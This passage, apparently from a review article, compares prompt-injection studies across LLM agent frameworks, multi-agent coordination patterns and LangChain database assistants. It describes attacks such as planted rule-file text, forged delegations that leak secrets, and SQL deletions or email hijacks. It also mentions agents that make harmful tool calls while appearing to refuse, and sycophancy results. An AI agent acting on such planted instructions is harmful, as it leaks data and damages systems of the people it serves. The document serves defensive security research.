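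√(0.400 × 0.600 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 72) ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 percentage points. The gap of 8.6 points is about 1.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the frameworks were equally safe. With 120 cases on each, it would still be only about 1.3 standard errors. The 35-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw, by contrast, is nearly six.

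Missing settings could also bias the comparison. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in the cases about running computer systems as in the legal cases. If the 72 cases left out the legal setting, Nanobot would look worse without being any less secure.

NemoClaw's sandbox should reduce harm by restricting files and network connections, but many of these attacks succeeded when the agent wrote a secret into a document that the user had asked for, which a network rule does not prevent. The result is therefore little evidence of whether NemoClaw would stop an agent from sending the same secret to an unknown server.

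Changing the contents of the workspace had a much larger effect than changing the framework. In eight data-theft cases with Sonnet 4.6, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified coworkers by name, and 19 when Wei and colleagues replaced the names with job titles. They think the agent had trusted an attacker's email because the sender's name matched a known coworker. Eight cases is a small sample, but the model and the harmful request stayed the same, so details that belong to the application can matter.

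### Two products built on one framework

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, reported a much wider gap. They tested six related agents on 205 cases. When OpenClaw and KimiClaw both used Kimi K2.5, attacks that tried to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw. Attacks that brought in outside tools or other resources succeeded 14.29% of the time on OpenClaw and 57.14% on KimiClaw.

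The team attributed the difference to the "framework layer", including how KimiClaw carries out long sequences of actions. However, KimiClaw is a hosted product that Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw. It passes a user's request to an OpenClaw gateway, which manages the session and calls the tools. The comparison is therefore closer to two applications on one framework, and it may be better evidence that vulnerabilities come from application design than that they come from frameworks. The samples also seem small, since 8.33% and 66.67% match one and eight successes in 12 cases.

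Two other studies used more clearly separate frameworks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026), direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 58.8% of the time on OpenAI's Agents SDK and 38.6% of the time on OpenClaw. The paper also describes agents that made a harmful tool call and then refused, which was common with OpenAI's models on the Agents SDK and with Gemini 3 Pro on Google's framework. A researcher who read only the final replies would have recorded those cases as refusals.

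*AgentCanary* (2026) compares results for the same tasks on OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The framework changed a model's security score by up to 15 points, but no framework was best for every model, and the effect sometimes reversed. DeepSeek's score fell on Hermes partly because Hermes had stricter rules for tool calls. DeepSeek tended to use tools by trial and error, so more of its calls failed early and more of its tasks stayed unfinished. Part of the measured difference may therefore reflect how well the model and framework worked together rather than how well either resisted attack.

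### The same planted text in different coding agents

A company that changes frameworks also needs to know whether an attack written for its old framework will still work. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted text in a rule file, which tells a coding agent how to work on a project. The text was meant to make the agent's code use a software package chosen by the attacker. They developed it on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, then tried it in five other coding agents with the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

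They gave each attack two scores. One counts code that imported the attacker's package, and the other counts code that also ran and activated it. The averages below give equal weight to each of the five legitimate packages the attack tried to replace.

| Coding agent | Imported in place of pandas | Imported in place of NumPy | Imported, average of five packages | Ran, average of five packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
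| OpenCode | 84.8% | 15.9% | 60.3% | 51.6% |
| Kilo Code | 72.8% | 18.3% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Cline | 88.1% | 42.7% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
| Aider | 50.0% | 94.6% | 77.8% | 59.4% |
| Pi Coding Agent | 95.8% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 77.9% |

The average import rate differs by more than 35 percentage points between OpenCode and Pi, even with the same model and planted text. This gap is some of the best evidence that the software around a model matters. When the model stayed fixed, the researchers found almost no relation between an agent's coding ability and its vulnerability. They suggest that most of the variation comes from the agents' different standing instructions and the order in which each agent arranges material for the model.

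But the ranking depends on which package the attack replaced. OpenCode was far safer than Aider when the attack replaced NumPy, and far less safe when it replaced pandas. The ranking also depends on the score used, since Aider imported the attacker's package more often than Cline did, but Aider's code ran it less often. The two scores cover slightly different tasks because the second excludes tasks where the agent's code would not have run even without an attack.

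These agents are also finished products with their own instructions and tools, so the comparison changes the application along with the framework. The team switched off the steps that ask a person for approval, which removed one way the products might differ. Because the text was developed on OpenHands, a low rate elsewhere may mean only that an attacker would have to adapt it. The paper also gives two import rates for NumPy on OpenHands, 81.8% in one table and 24.7% in another, for what seems to be the same combination.

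Frameworks can expose the same entry point to attackers and still produce different results. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, each tool supplies its own name and description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every framework passes these to the model without validating them. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that with the same model, instructions added to a tool's description prompted extra actions in 297 of 300 tasks on one framework and in none of 300 on another.

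### A comparison that would settle the matter

None of these experiments combined a comparison of the same application on different frameworks with several models and enough repetitions of every test. A decisive comparison would need to do all of this and record attempts and harm separately.

A controlled comparison would use several applications, perhaps a shop assistant, a data analyst and a coding agent, each built on every framework with the same tools, permissions and data. Each build would need two versions, one with the framework's default settings, which many developers accept, and one with settings as similar as possible across frameworks. A gap between frameworks that appeared only in the default versions would come from settings that developers can change. The agents would also have to coordinate in the same way on each framework, which they did not in Nguyen and Husain's study.

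A comparison of frameworks should test several models, because opposite effects on different models can cancel out in an average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models both directly and in three kinds of surrounding software. He measured traits such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not prompt injection, but his method would suit it. On average, two of the three kinds changed scores by at most two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered the safety score by 7.3 points. With this third kind, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

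Gringras also registered his plan before collecting the main data, hid from the scorer which setup had produced each answer, and decided in advance how small a difference would count as none. That last step is important for the claim that vulnerability to injection is the same on every framework. A large study can show that any gap between two frameworks is probably smaller than, say, five points, but a small study that finds no gap doesn't show that they are equal.

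Experimenters would have to repeat each test on the same framework before they could attribute a changed result to a different one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this for ordinary coding tasks with seven models and three coding frameworks. Switching frameworks changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same framework. Particular models were exceptions, with OpenCode trailing another framework by eight or nine points on one model and leading by 14 on another. It is unknown whether attack results vary as much between runs, but single runs like Nguyen and Husain's can't rule it out.

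A study also needs enough different attacks. With independent samples and the usual 5% threshold, it would need about 520 cases on each framework to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 40.0% and 48.6%. For a gap between 40% and 60%, it would need about 95. Repeating one case many times is a poor substitute for new cases, because it mainly shows how that case behaves. Using the same cases on both frameworks would help, because both would then be tested on the same difficult cases.

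Researchers should test every framework with some attacks that are worded identically for all frameworks and others adapted to that framework, allowing the same time and number of attempts for each framework. The identical attacks would show whether text planted on a public page threatens users of many frameworks, and the adapted ones would show how well each framework resists an attacker who has studied it.

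For each run, the researchers would record whether the model requested the harmful action, whether the software carried it out, whether the damage occurred and whether the agent finished the user's task. They would categorize invented results like Grok 2's separately. The table shows how they might interpret the results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One framework is safer with every model and application, even with matched settings | The framework's own code or wording |
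| The gap disappears when the settings match | Defaults that developers inherit |
| The safer framework changes with the model | The combination of model and framework |
| Applications on one framework differ more than the same application on two frameworks | Application design |
| Models make harmful requests equally often, but harm differs | Tool checks, permissions or sandboxes |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would take 30,000 runs with two frameworks, two versions of three applications, five models, 100 attacks per application and five runs of each. This is slightly more than the 26,220 in INFUSE and about half as many as Gringras scored, though long agent runs cost more than short answers.

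The result would apply only to the versions tested. CrewAI has changed its tools since Nguyen and Husain's study, so repeating it today might give a different gap even if CrewAI's agents still worked together the same way.

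## Whether the way agents are coordinated changes the risk

Nguyen and Husain suspected that attacks succeeded less often on AutoGen because its agents handed work to one another directly, but they did not test this. Other researchers have examined coordination more closely, some by attacking the messages between agents and others by changing how the agents took turns while keeping the framework the same.

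### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its single assistant with three agents. A mail agent reads suppliers' emails, an orders agent looks up purchases, and a refunds agent can return money to customers. Something has to decide which agent acts next.

Under central orchestration, a lead agent reads the request, plans the steps, assigns each step to a specialist agent and tracks progress. Under fixed turn-taking, the agents contribute in a set order and none of them plans the whole task. Under direct handoffs, the active agent chooses which agent takes over, so a mail agent can pass a complaint straight to a refunds agent.

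Kavathekar and colleagues tested all three patterns in AutoGen, where they are called Magentic-One, Round Robin and Swarm. They also tested the first two in CrewAI, but found no equivalent of Swarm there.

The patterns also affect what each agent receives. In Swarm, all the agents share one record of the conversation, so text planted in a supplier's email also reaches the refunds agent. An orchestrator may pass on only a summary, which can remove the attacker's text but can also remove any sign that the text came from a stranger.

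### How a report becomes an order

Dividing work among agents seems to offer some protection, since an attacker who manipulates an agent that only handles mail cannot use it to make payments directly. But other agents act on the mail agent's output, so the attacker may still be able to trigger a payment through them.

This is the confused deputy that David C of the NCSC described, a program tricked into misusing its access, but with more than one agent involved. In the furniture shop, the deputy is the refunds agent, and the attacker reaches it through another agent. If a supplier's email falsely states that the shop has approved a refund, the mail agent may report that statement accurately. The orchestrator may then treat it as the mail agent's own finding and ask the refunds agent to pay. Every agent has stayed within its permissions, and the mail agent has arguably done its job well.

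*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations from the security firm Trail of Bits, treats this flow of control between agents as a new target for attackers. A research assistant that opens a hostile web page could run the attacker's code, even if the agent that read the page could not run code itself.

The problem is easy to reproduce on different frameworks. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built the same workflows on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all with GPT-4o-mini. In one experiment, a project summary contained a false request, supposedly backed by an administrator, to read a protected file. On all four frameworks, one agent copied the request into a handoff, and a second agent with access to the file read it and put the secret in the final report.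 Adding a check on whether the first agent had the right to delegate the task stopped the attack on all four. An attack using a forged approval from a reviewer produced the same pattern.

Taking tools away from the first agent did not help either. In another experiment, an agent with no access to files decoded a hidden instruction, and the software automatically passed the agent's output to a second agent that could create files. The second agent created a file on every framework, although on LangChain a decoding error gave it the wrong name.

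The agreement between the four frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lazer and colleagues deliberately left the check out of the vulnerable versions. They also reported each experiment only as a success or failure, without rates. Still, none of the frameworks added the check by default, so a developer who assumes it exists would be wrong about all four.

### Attacks aimed at the orchestrator

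*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often this kind of attack works. The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, which gives its agents fixed roles in a software-development team. They put the attacker's text in a web page or a file on the user's computer, and counted an attack as successful if the system ran the attacker's code. They ran each variant ten times.

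Older injection templates, which order the model to abandon its task, succeeded in 0–1% of attempts. The new attacks targeted coordination between agents and often succeeded against the same systems. Their text resembled information the system needed to continue, so an agent could pass it on without recognising an attack, and the orchestrator would then call on an agent that could run code.

Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran on all three frameworks. The table gives their results for MetaGPT and CrewAI.

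| Framework | Web page, GPT-4o | Web page, GPT-4o-mini | Local file, GPT-4o | Local file, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | 68% | 48% |

AutoGen has several results in each column because the researchers tested three of its coordination patterns. With two models and two routes, that makes 12 comparisons with CrewAI, and AutoGen did worse in ten. The paper's summary appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. Recalculated from the results for each model, the averages for the three patterns are 67%, 70% and 77% for web pages, and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files. They cover every model that ran on AutoGen, so they aren't directly comparable with the CrewAI figures in the table.

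AutoGen did worse than CrewAI, the reverse of what Nguyen and Husain found in their 130 tests. The ten comparisons are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be because they reuse the same four CrewAI results, and the wording of the web attack also differed slightly between frameworks. Nguyen and Husain's result had similar problems, so there is no good reason to accept one ranking and dismiss the other.

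Both rankings could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the attacker was usually the user, and more than half the tests tried to extract instructions or tool descriptions. Triedman and colleagues planted text in outside material and counted an attack as successful only if code ran. They also tested three AutoGen patterns, while Nguyen and Husain tested one. A framework could be better at making an agent refuse a suspicious user but worse at stopping a false report from reaching the agent that runs code.

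MetaGPT is the clearest example of why a single ranking may not exist. With GPT-4o, it was 28 percentage points worse than CrewAI against hostile web pages and 60 points better against hostile files. Suppose that a share *w* of the attacks on a product arrive through web pages and the rest through files. The two frameworks are then equally vulnerable when

90*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 62*w* + 68(1 − *w*),

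which gives *w* ≈ 0.68. MetaGPT would be the safer choice below that share and CrewAI above it. With GPT-4o-mini the balance tips at about 0.52. So a company whose agents mainly read uploaded documents and a company whose agents mainly browse the web could look at the same results and sensibly buy different frameworks.

Even that assumes MetaGPT's low rate for files reflects real resistance. The rate could also be low because the file's text seldom reached an agent in a usable form, in which case a small change to how the application loads files might remove the protection.

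### Changing the pattern and keeping the framework

The comparison of frameworks doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the frameworks also differ in other ways. In their AutoGen tests, Kavathekar and colleagues changed the coordination pattern but kept the framework, agents and attack cases the same. A direct or indirect injection counted as successful if an agent called a harmful tool that the researchers had added for the test. The averages below cover ten models, with 50 cases of each type of attack per model. The figures for direct injection, and the Swarm average for indirect injection, come from adding up the paper's results for each model.

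| Pattern in AutoGen | Indirect injection, average | Indirect injection, GPT-4o | Direct injection, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | 27.4% | 8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed turns | 56.4% | 50% | 78.6% |
| Direct handoffs | 51.8% | 38% | 67.6% |

For indirect injection, the central orchestrator was clearly the safest. All ten models did worse with direct handoffs, and nine did worse with fixed turns. The exception was GPT-4, which did equally badly with fixed turns and an orchestrator. Against GPT-4o, four of 50 attacks succeeded with an orchestrator, compared with 25 with fixed turns. The orchestrator also got more done, so its safety can't be explained by inactivity. On harmless tasks, GPT-4o made 79% of the necessary tool calls with an orchestrator, 49% with fixed turns and 44% with handoffs.

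With an orchestrator, though, GPT-4o refused in only one of the 50 cases. In another 45, it did not refuse, but the attack still failed. One likely reason is that the orchestrator plans from the user's request before any agent reads the planted text, then assigns work from that plan. With fixed turns, the next agent acts on whatever is already in the conversation.

That explanation would also explain why the orchestrator has no advantage against direct injection, where the attack is part of the request it plans from. The handoff pattern's lower average for direct injection comes mostly from two Gemini models, which refused often under handoffs but rarely under an orchestrator. The other eight models average 80.0% with an orchestrator and 78.5% with handoffs.

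An orchestrator protected AutoGen in this experiment, whereas Triedman and colleagues often succeeded by misleading one. The type of attack may explain the difference. Kavathekar and colleagues' planted texts told an agent outright to use a harmful tool and were not designed to pass as a report that the orchestrator should act on. An orchestrator that sticks to its plan may filter out such crude commands and still be easy to mislead about what the plan requires. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure.

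An orchestrator can also make other kinds of misuse easier. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested browsing agents on harmful requests from the user, without prompt injection. Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of the requests when it worked alone. The figure rose to 36% when an orchestrator directed specialists, perhaps because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking part of the job. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with single agents ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B.

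### Roles and shared models

Two systems with the same coordination pattern can respond very differently to the same attack. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the connections between agents fixed and rewrote the agents' roles. An attack that had succeeded almost every time became largely ineffective under some of the new roles. The effect of changing the connections also depended on the roles, so the two had to be assessed together.

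The same study compared six multi-agent systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, on 1,356 cases in which a single agent turned malicious or passed on planted text. Among the more complex systems, those with an agent assigned to criticise the others' work were generally more secure. But CAMEL, one of the two examples, is weak evidence that critics help. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, attackers never diverted it to a different task, but it answered only 7.3% of the questions correctly without an attack. AutoGen answered 67.2% correctly without an attack, and attackers diverted it in 47.4% of cases. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it failed to carry out users' tasks.

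Another design choice is whether the agents share a model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines teams of robots under one control system, where a single model call directed every robot, so text aimed at one could affect the others. Giving each robot its own call made the attacks less successful but did not eliminate them. Separate calls keep an attacker's text from entering every agent's context at once, but one agent can still accept another's output as true.

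### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried to list and then close all the ways into a multi-agent system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five specialist agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output. All six agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

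The researchers identified 14 routes and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the three routes that began with user input and 43% of the time on the four that began with tool output. The rate was 31% on the four routes that went through messages between agents, such as a reply formatted to resemble a system message, and 28% on the three that misled the orchestrator about where to send work, how to combine results or when to stop. Across all 14 routes, the rate was 31.2%.

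They then added four defences outside the model:

- Each message between agents carried a digital signature and a record of where its contents had come from.
- A filter at every agent's boundary checked the format and length of messages and looked for instructions hidden in data.
- The infrastructure gave each agent access only to the tools its role required.
- A separate monitor looked for unusual traffic, such as a message to an agent that had no part in the task.

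| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Misleading the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall rate fell to 4.2% with all four defences in place. Each defence worked well against one route of attack and poorly against others. For instance, signing messages did nothing against hostile documents, and filters did nothing about messages between agents. A developer who tested only one route could easily conclude that a single defence was enough.

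A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a confused deputy signs its messages like any other agent. If the mail agent in the furniture shop repeats a supplier's false claim, the signature on its report will still be valid. Any protection against this has to come from the record of origin, where the refunds agent could see that the claim began in an outside email. Paul and Nandy tested the signature and the record together, so their figures don't separate the two effects.

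The overall rate of 4.2% also doesn't match the table. Weighting the last row by the number of routes in each column gives about 3.2%. Some figures can't come from simple counts either, since 1.2% of the 200 attempts on messages between agents would be 2.4 attempts. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the fall, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The study's design could have biased the results in either direction. Paul and Nandy tried each route on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate, so a system running on any one of them might have done better even without the new defences. On the other hand, they used a fixed set of texts that they had revised to get past the agents' instructions, and an attacker who knew about the new defences could revise them again. The defences added about 225 milliseconds to a workflow of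 4.8 seconds, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The paper doesn't report how often the agents completed their work, so the effect on users is uncertain.

Paul and Nandy do not name the agent framework they used, so a buyer can't use their study to choose between AutoGen and CrewAI. The study does suggest that how a system handles messages between agents matters a great deal with either framework.

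### Whose choice the pattern is

AutoGen offers several ways to coordinate agents, so Nguyen and Husain were partly comparing two designs, either of which a developer could have changed. If a framework offered only one way to coordinate agents, the risks of that pattern would come from the framework.

Kavathekar and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the effects of the pattern and the framework. The table shows their average safety scores, now including fixed turns, for the same six models as before (every model that ran on both frameworks except Llama 3.1 8B). Higher scores are safer.

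| Pattern | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Fixed turns | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Direct handoffs | 27.7 | Not available |

Switching from an orchestrator to fixed turns within AutoGen made results 9.6 points worse, while switching from AutoGen to CrewAI and keeping an orchestrator made them 0.4 points worse. On these figures, a developer worried about injection should think harder about the coordination pattern than about the framework.

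But the second row complicates this advice, because fixed turns were 5.4 points safer on CrewAI. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI benefits from assigning each task to an agent at the start rather than during the work. If they are right, the security of fixed turns depends partly on how a framework's maintainers implement them, so a developer who chooses what looks like the same pattern in two frameworks can get different levels of security.

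Developers may not have much freedom to choose a pattern in practice either. A team that follows a framework's tutorial will probably use the tutorial's pattern, much as most chatbot owners kept their plugin's template. A safer pattern may also suit the product badly. For example, an orchestrator adds a step between the customer and the specialist, which a shop might accept for refunds but not for a live conversation.

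The check that stopped false delegations in Lazer and colleagues' experiments also came partly from the framework and partly from the application. They built it from application code on LangChain, fixed routing on LangGraph, a supervising agent on AutoGen, and configured permissions and runtime restrictions on OpenClaw. Each framework provided somewhere to put the check, but the researchers had to decide what each agent could ask for. They declined to rank the frameworks by intrinsic security because their results described particular configurations. For the furniture shop, somebody still has to decide that a supplier's email doesn't justify a refund, which the framework's maintainers can't do without knowing the supplier.

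## What decides whether SQL injection and credential theft succeed

A refunds agent that pays out on a supplier's false claim is misusing access that the shop gave it. Attacks on an agent's database usually work the same way. The agent sends the harmful query through a login that has permission to run it, so the attacker doesn't need the password.

### From a question to a query and back

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) coined the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. The paper first appeared in 2023 and describes how LangChain's ready-made database assistant worked at the time. In their example, a visitor to a job site asks its chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London.

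The application passes the question to LangChain, which inserts it into a prompt template containing instructions for the model and a description of the database's tables. The model replies with an SQL query. LangChain extracts the query and runs it over a database connection that the application's developer set up. It then adds the returned rows to that prompt and calls the model again. The model writes an answer in plain English, and the application shows it to the visitor.

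An attacker can add text through the question or through the rows that the database returns. Those rows can include text that strangers wrote, such as job advertisements, and the model reads it alongside its instructions. In the version that Pedro and colleagues tested, LangChain ran whatever query the model produced.

LangChain offered this assistant in two forms. The "SQL chain" ran one query for each question. The "SQL agent" could run several queries, using each result to choose the next.

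### Fixed queries and queries that the model writes

Developers don't have to let a model write SQL. The furniture shop could instead give its assistant a tool built around one fixed query:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The question marks are parameters. The model supplies the order number, and the shop's code supplies the customer number from the login session. As with the web shop's surname lookup, the database never runs the model's value as SQL. Even an attacker with complete control of the model can only change the order number, and the query returns nothing unless that order belongs to the logged-in customer.

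Parameters provide only part of that protection. If the developer leaves out the customer condition, or lets the model fill in the customer number, SQL injection is still impossible but anyone can look up anyone else's order. One of Unit 42's nine attacks exploited a gap like this. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify it separately from SQL injection, because the model sends an ordinary request to a service that fails to check who is asking.

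When the model writes the whole query, as it does in LangChain's assistant, parameters can't help in the same way because there is no fixed command to protect and no slot for the untrusted part. For this reason, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the study, rejects conventional tools for cleaning SQL input. A query that deletes the customer table is valid SQL, and an administrator might write the same one.

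The conference version therefore advises developers to use parameterised queries or purpose-built functions instead of letting the model write SQL directly. This advice suits a help desk, which may need only a dozen queries, better than a sales analyst who wants to ask questions that nobody anticipated. The developer of a tool for that analyst still has to decide what the model's queries may read and change.

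### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues built the job site with LangChain 0.0.189, GPT-3.5 and a PostgreSQL database. One table held users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another held job postings. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of command. The researchers acknowledged that this was naive, but they wanted to test the model as the only safeguard. They ran each attack 30 times.

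| Attacker's goal | How the attack arrived | Chatbot's instructions | Success, SQL chain | Success, SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table of users | Typed | LangChain's default | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's details | Typed | LangChain's default | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole table of users | Typed | LangChain's default | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the table of users | Typed | Changes forbidden | 100% | 100% |
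| Read another user's details | Typed | Other users' data forbidden | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot deny that any jobs exist | Planted in a job posting | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Replace a victim's email address | Planted in a job posting | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

The three attacks on the default instructions took no skill. The attacker could ask the model in plain English to change someone's phone number, and the model generated the SQL.

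Stricter instructions stopped the simplest attacks. When the researchers instructed the model to refuse any change to the database, it did not carry out a simple request to delete the table. They got past this restriction by imitating the record of an earlier, apparently successful deletion. Their instructions also identified the user making the request and prohibited the model from returning anyone else's data. When asked for another user's email address, the model wrote a query for a record that belonged to both users at once, which returned nothing. But it returned the address when the attacker claimed to be the other user.

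The email attack is the most serious planted attack, because anyone who controls an account's email address can often reset its password. It needs at least two queries, one to change the address and another to answer the victim's real question so that nothing looks wrong. The SQL chain could run only one query per question, so a developer who chose it over the SQL agent was safe from this attack. That developer was more exposed to the attack that hid the job postings, which worked in every run on the chain and in 60% of runs on the agent.

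The 100% figures show how reliably a carefully prepared text worked, not how often an attacker succeeds. For the conference version, two hired security analysts, who were still learning, practised on the same job site. They wrote 361 attack texts, of which 75 (about 21%) achieved one of the researchers' goals.

### Other models and another framework

Pedro and colleagues also tried the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the SQL agent. On the other four and GPT-3.5, every attack on the restricted chatbot except the email attack worked in at least one form.

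PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but then either mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating it without answering. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to resistance to the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The 2023 version of the paper says the team could not reproduce the email attack on GPT-4, but the conference version lists it as a success.

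For the conference version, the researchers moved to LangChain 0.1.0, repeated each attack 20 times and reported the same success rates. They also rebuilt the site on LlamaIndex 0.9.31 and reproduced the attacks there, but gave no separate rates. Changing the framework therefore made no visible difference under the substitution test. But the researchers read LlamaIndex's source code and found its database component very similar to LangChain's, so the result may reflect a design flaw that both frameworks share. A framework that allowed only read queries would have given a different result.

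Newer models have replaced all seven, and current ones resist injection better, so the percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot built today. Database account permissions still matter as much as they did in 2023, because they take effect after the model has written its query.

### The default prompt and the database account

The experiment combined weaknesses from LangChain and the application. LangChain's default instructions did not forbid changes to the database or restrict whose data the chatbot could read, and LangChain ran the model's queries without checking them. The application supplied a database account with full access. Changing one of these at a time shows what each contributed.

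Pedro and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but left the database account's permissions the same. The attacks still worked, though they took more ingenuity. If a developer instead kept LangChain's default instructions and made the account read-only, no prompt could make the chatbot delete the users table, because the account would lack permission to do so. The chatbot could still disclose the whole table to a stranger.

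Most of the blame for deleted and altered records therefore falls on the application, because LangChain doesn't create database accounts or set their permissions. An application developer could fairly object that the framework makes it very easy to give a chatbot dangerous access to a database. The sample chatbot in the 2023 paper takes fewer than ten lines of code and connects to the database as "postgres", which is normally the administrator's account. The researchers wrote that sample for a demonstration, but a developer in a hurry might well use whatever login was available.

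*Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), gives both explanations. Many applications reuse the same templates and tools, so the same misconfigurations recur, and assistants often hold broad database credentials. The article also cites published flaws in frameworks, including CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509, and says that attackers could bypass some tools that were supposed to be read-only. A developer who relied on such a tool had tried to limit the model's access, but the framework failed to enforce that limit. A read-only database account would have been a second barrier.

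Public reports of anyone losing a customer database this way are rare. Pedro and colleagues suggest this is because companies disclose little and the technology is new. It may also be that few attackers have tried.

### Five existing applications

The conference version also tested five open-source applications. Two analysts each had up to three hours per application to try three attacks: changing the database directly, manipulating an answer through planted text, and changing the database through planted text. The team ran four of the applications on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the fifth on GPT-4 only. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that the applications' designs did not rule out.

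The researchers then trained a small model to write attacks and gave it up to 40 attempts at each combination. It succeeded in 11. Counting the results by model shows how much the attacker's skill mattered:

| Attacker | Succeeded on GPT-3.5 | Succeeded on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 10 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Automated tool | 9 of 11 | 2 of 12 |

GPT-4 gave no protection against people who had a few hours to attack it, but a company that tested its product only with the automated tool would have thought the model was a strong defence.

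The differences between applications are better evidence of where the weakness comes from. Dataherald used a modified LangChain agent, and its developers had added their own code to block changes to the database. Neither of the attacks that altered data could work there, although the analysts still manipulated an answer. Two sample applications built on LangChain had no such block, and the analysts made unauthorised changes through both. All three applications used LangChain, so Dataherald's extra code is the best explanation for the difference.

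Another application, qabot, called OpenAI's models directly, without LangChain or LlamaIndex. All three attacks worked on it with both models, so an application can have the same weakness without a framework. Na2SQL, built on LlamaIndex, ran only one query per question, which prevented the planted change but not the direct one.

Five applications are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and some were small projects. The team also installed them on its own machines to avoid attacking live sites. The tests therefore don't show what access real operators give their database accounts, which is the biggest factor in how much damage an attack does.

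### What the four defences stopped

In 2023 Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on an online bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. Without the defences, all seven attacks worked there too.

| Defence | How it works | What it stopped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | The chatbot connects through an account that can only read | Deletions and changes | Reading other people's records |
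| Query rewriting | Software limits each query to rows the current user may see | Reading other people's records | Changes, and any table the developer forgets to list |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other people's records | Questions that need too much data to preload |
| Guard model | A second model inspects the returned rows before the main model reads them | Planted text | Attacks that the guard misses |

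The permissions defence needs two database accounts, a read-only one for the chatbot and another for the rest of the site. The database enforces the limit with almost no slowdown. But an assistant that has to book, cancel or refund something can't use a read-only account, so its developer needs narrower permissions or fixed queries for those actions.

PostgreSQL, which Pedro and colleagues used, can protect individual records through row-level security, where the database adds a condition to every query so that it returns only certain rows. They describe permissions as too coarse for this because permissions apply to whole tables, which understates what databases can do. Their rewriting defence does much the same as row-level security, but with software outside the database. If user 5 requests everybody's email address, the software replaces the users table in the query with a version that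 contains only user 5's row. The developer must list every sensitive table and the right condition for each, and a new table has no protection until somebody lists it.

Preloading suits a small set of facts, such as a customer's name, address and last few orders. Larger amounts cost more to process and may not fit in the prompt. In the conference version's design, the model could still query the database if the preloaded data wasn't enough. A hijacked model might query it even when the data was enough, so a careful developer would remove the model's access to the tables whose data is preloaded.

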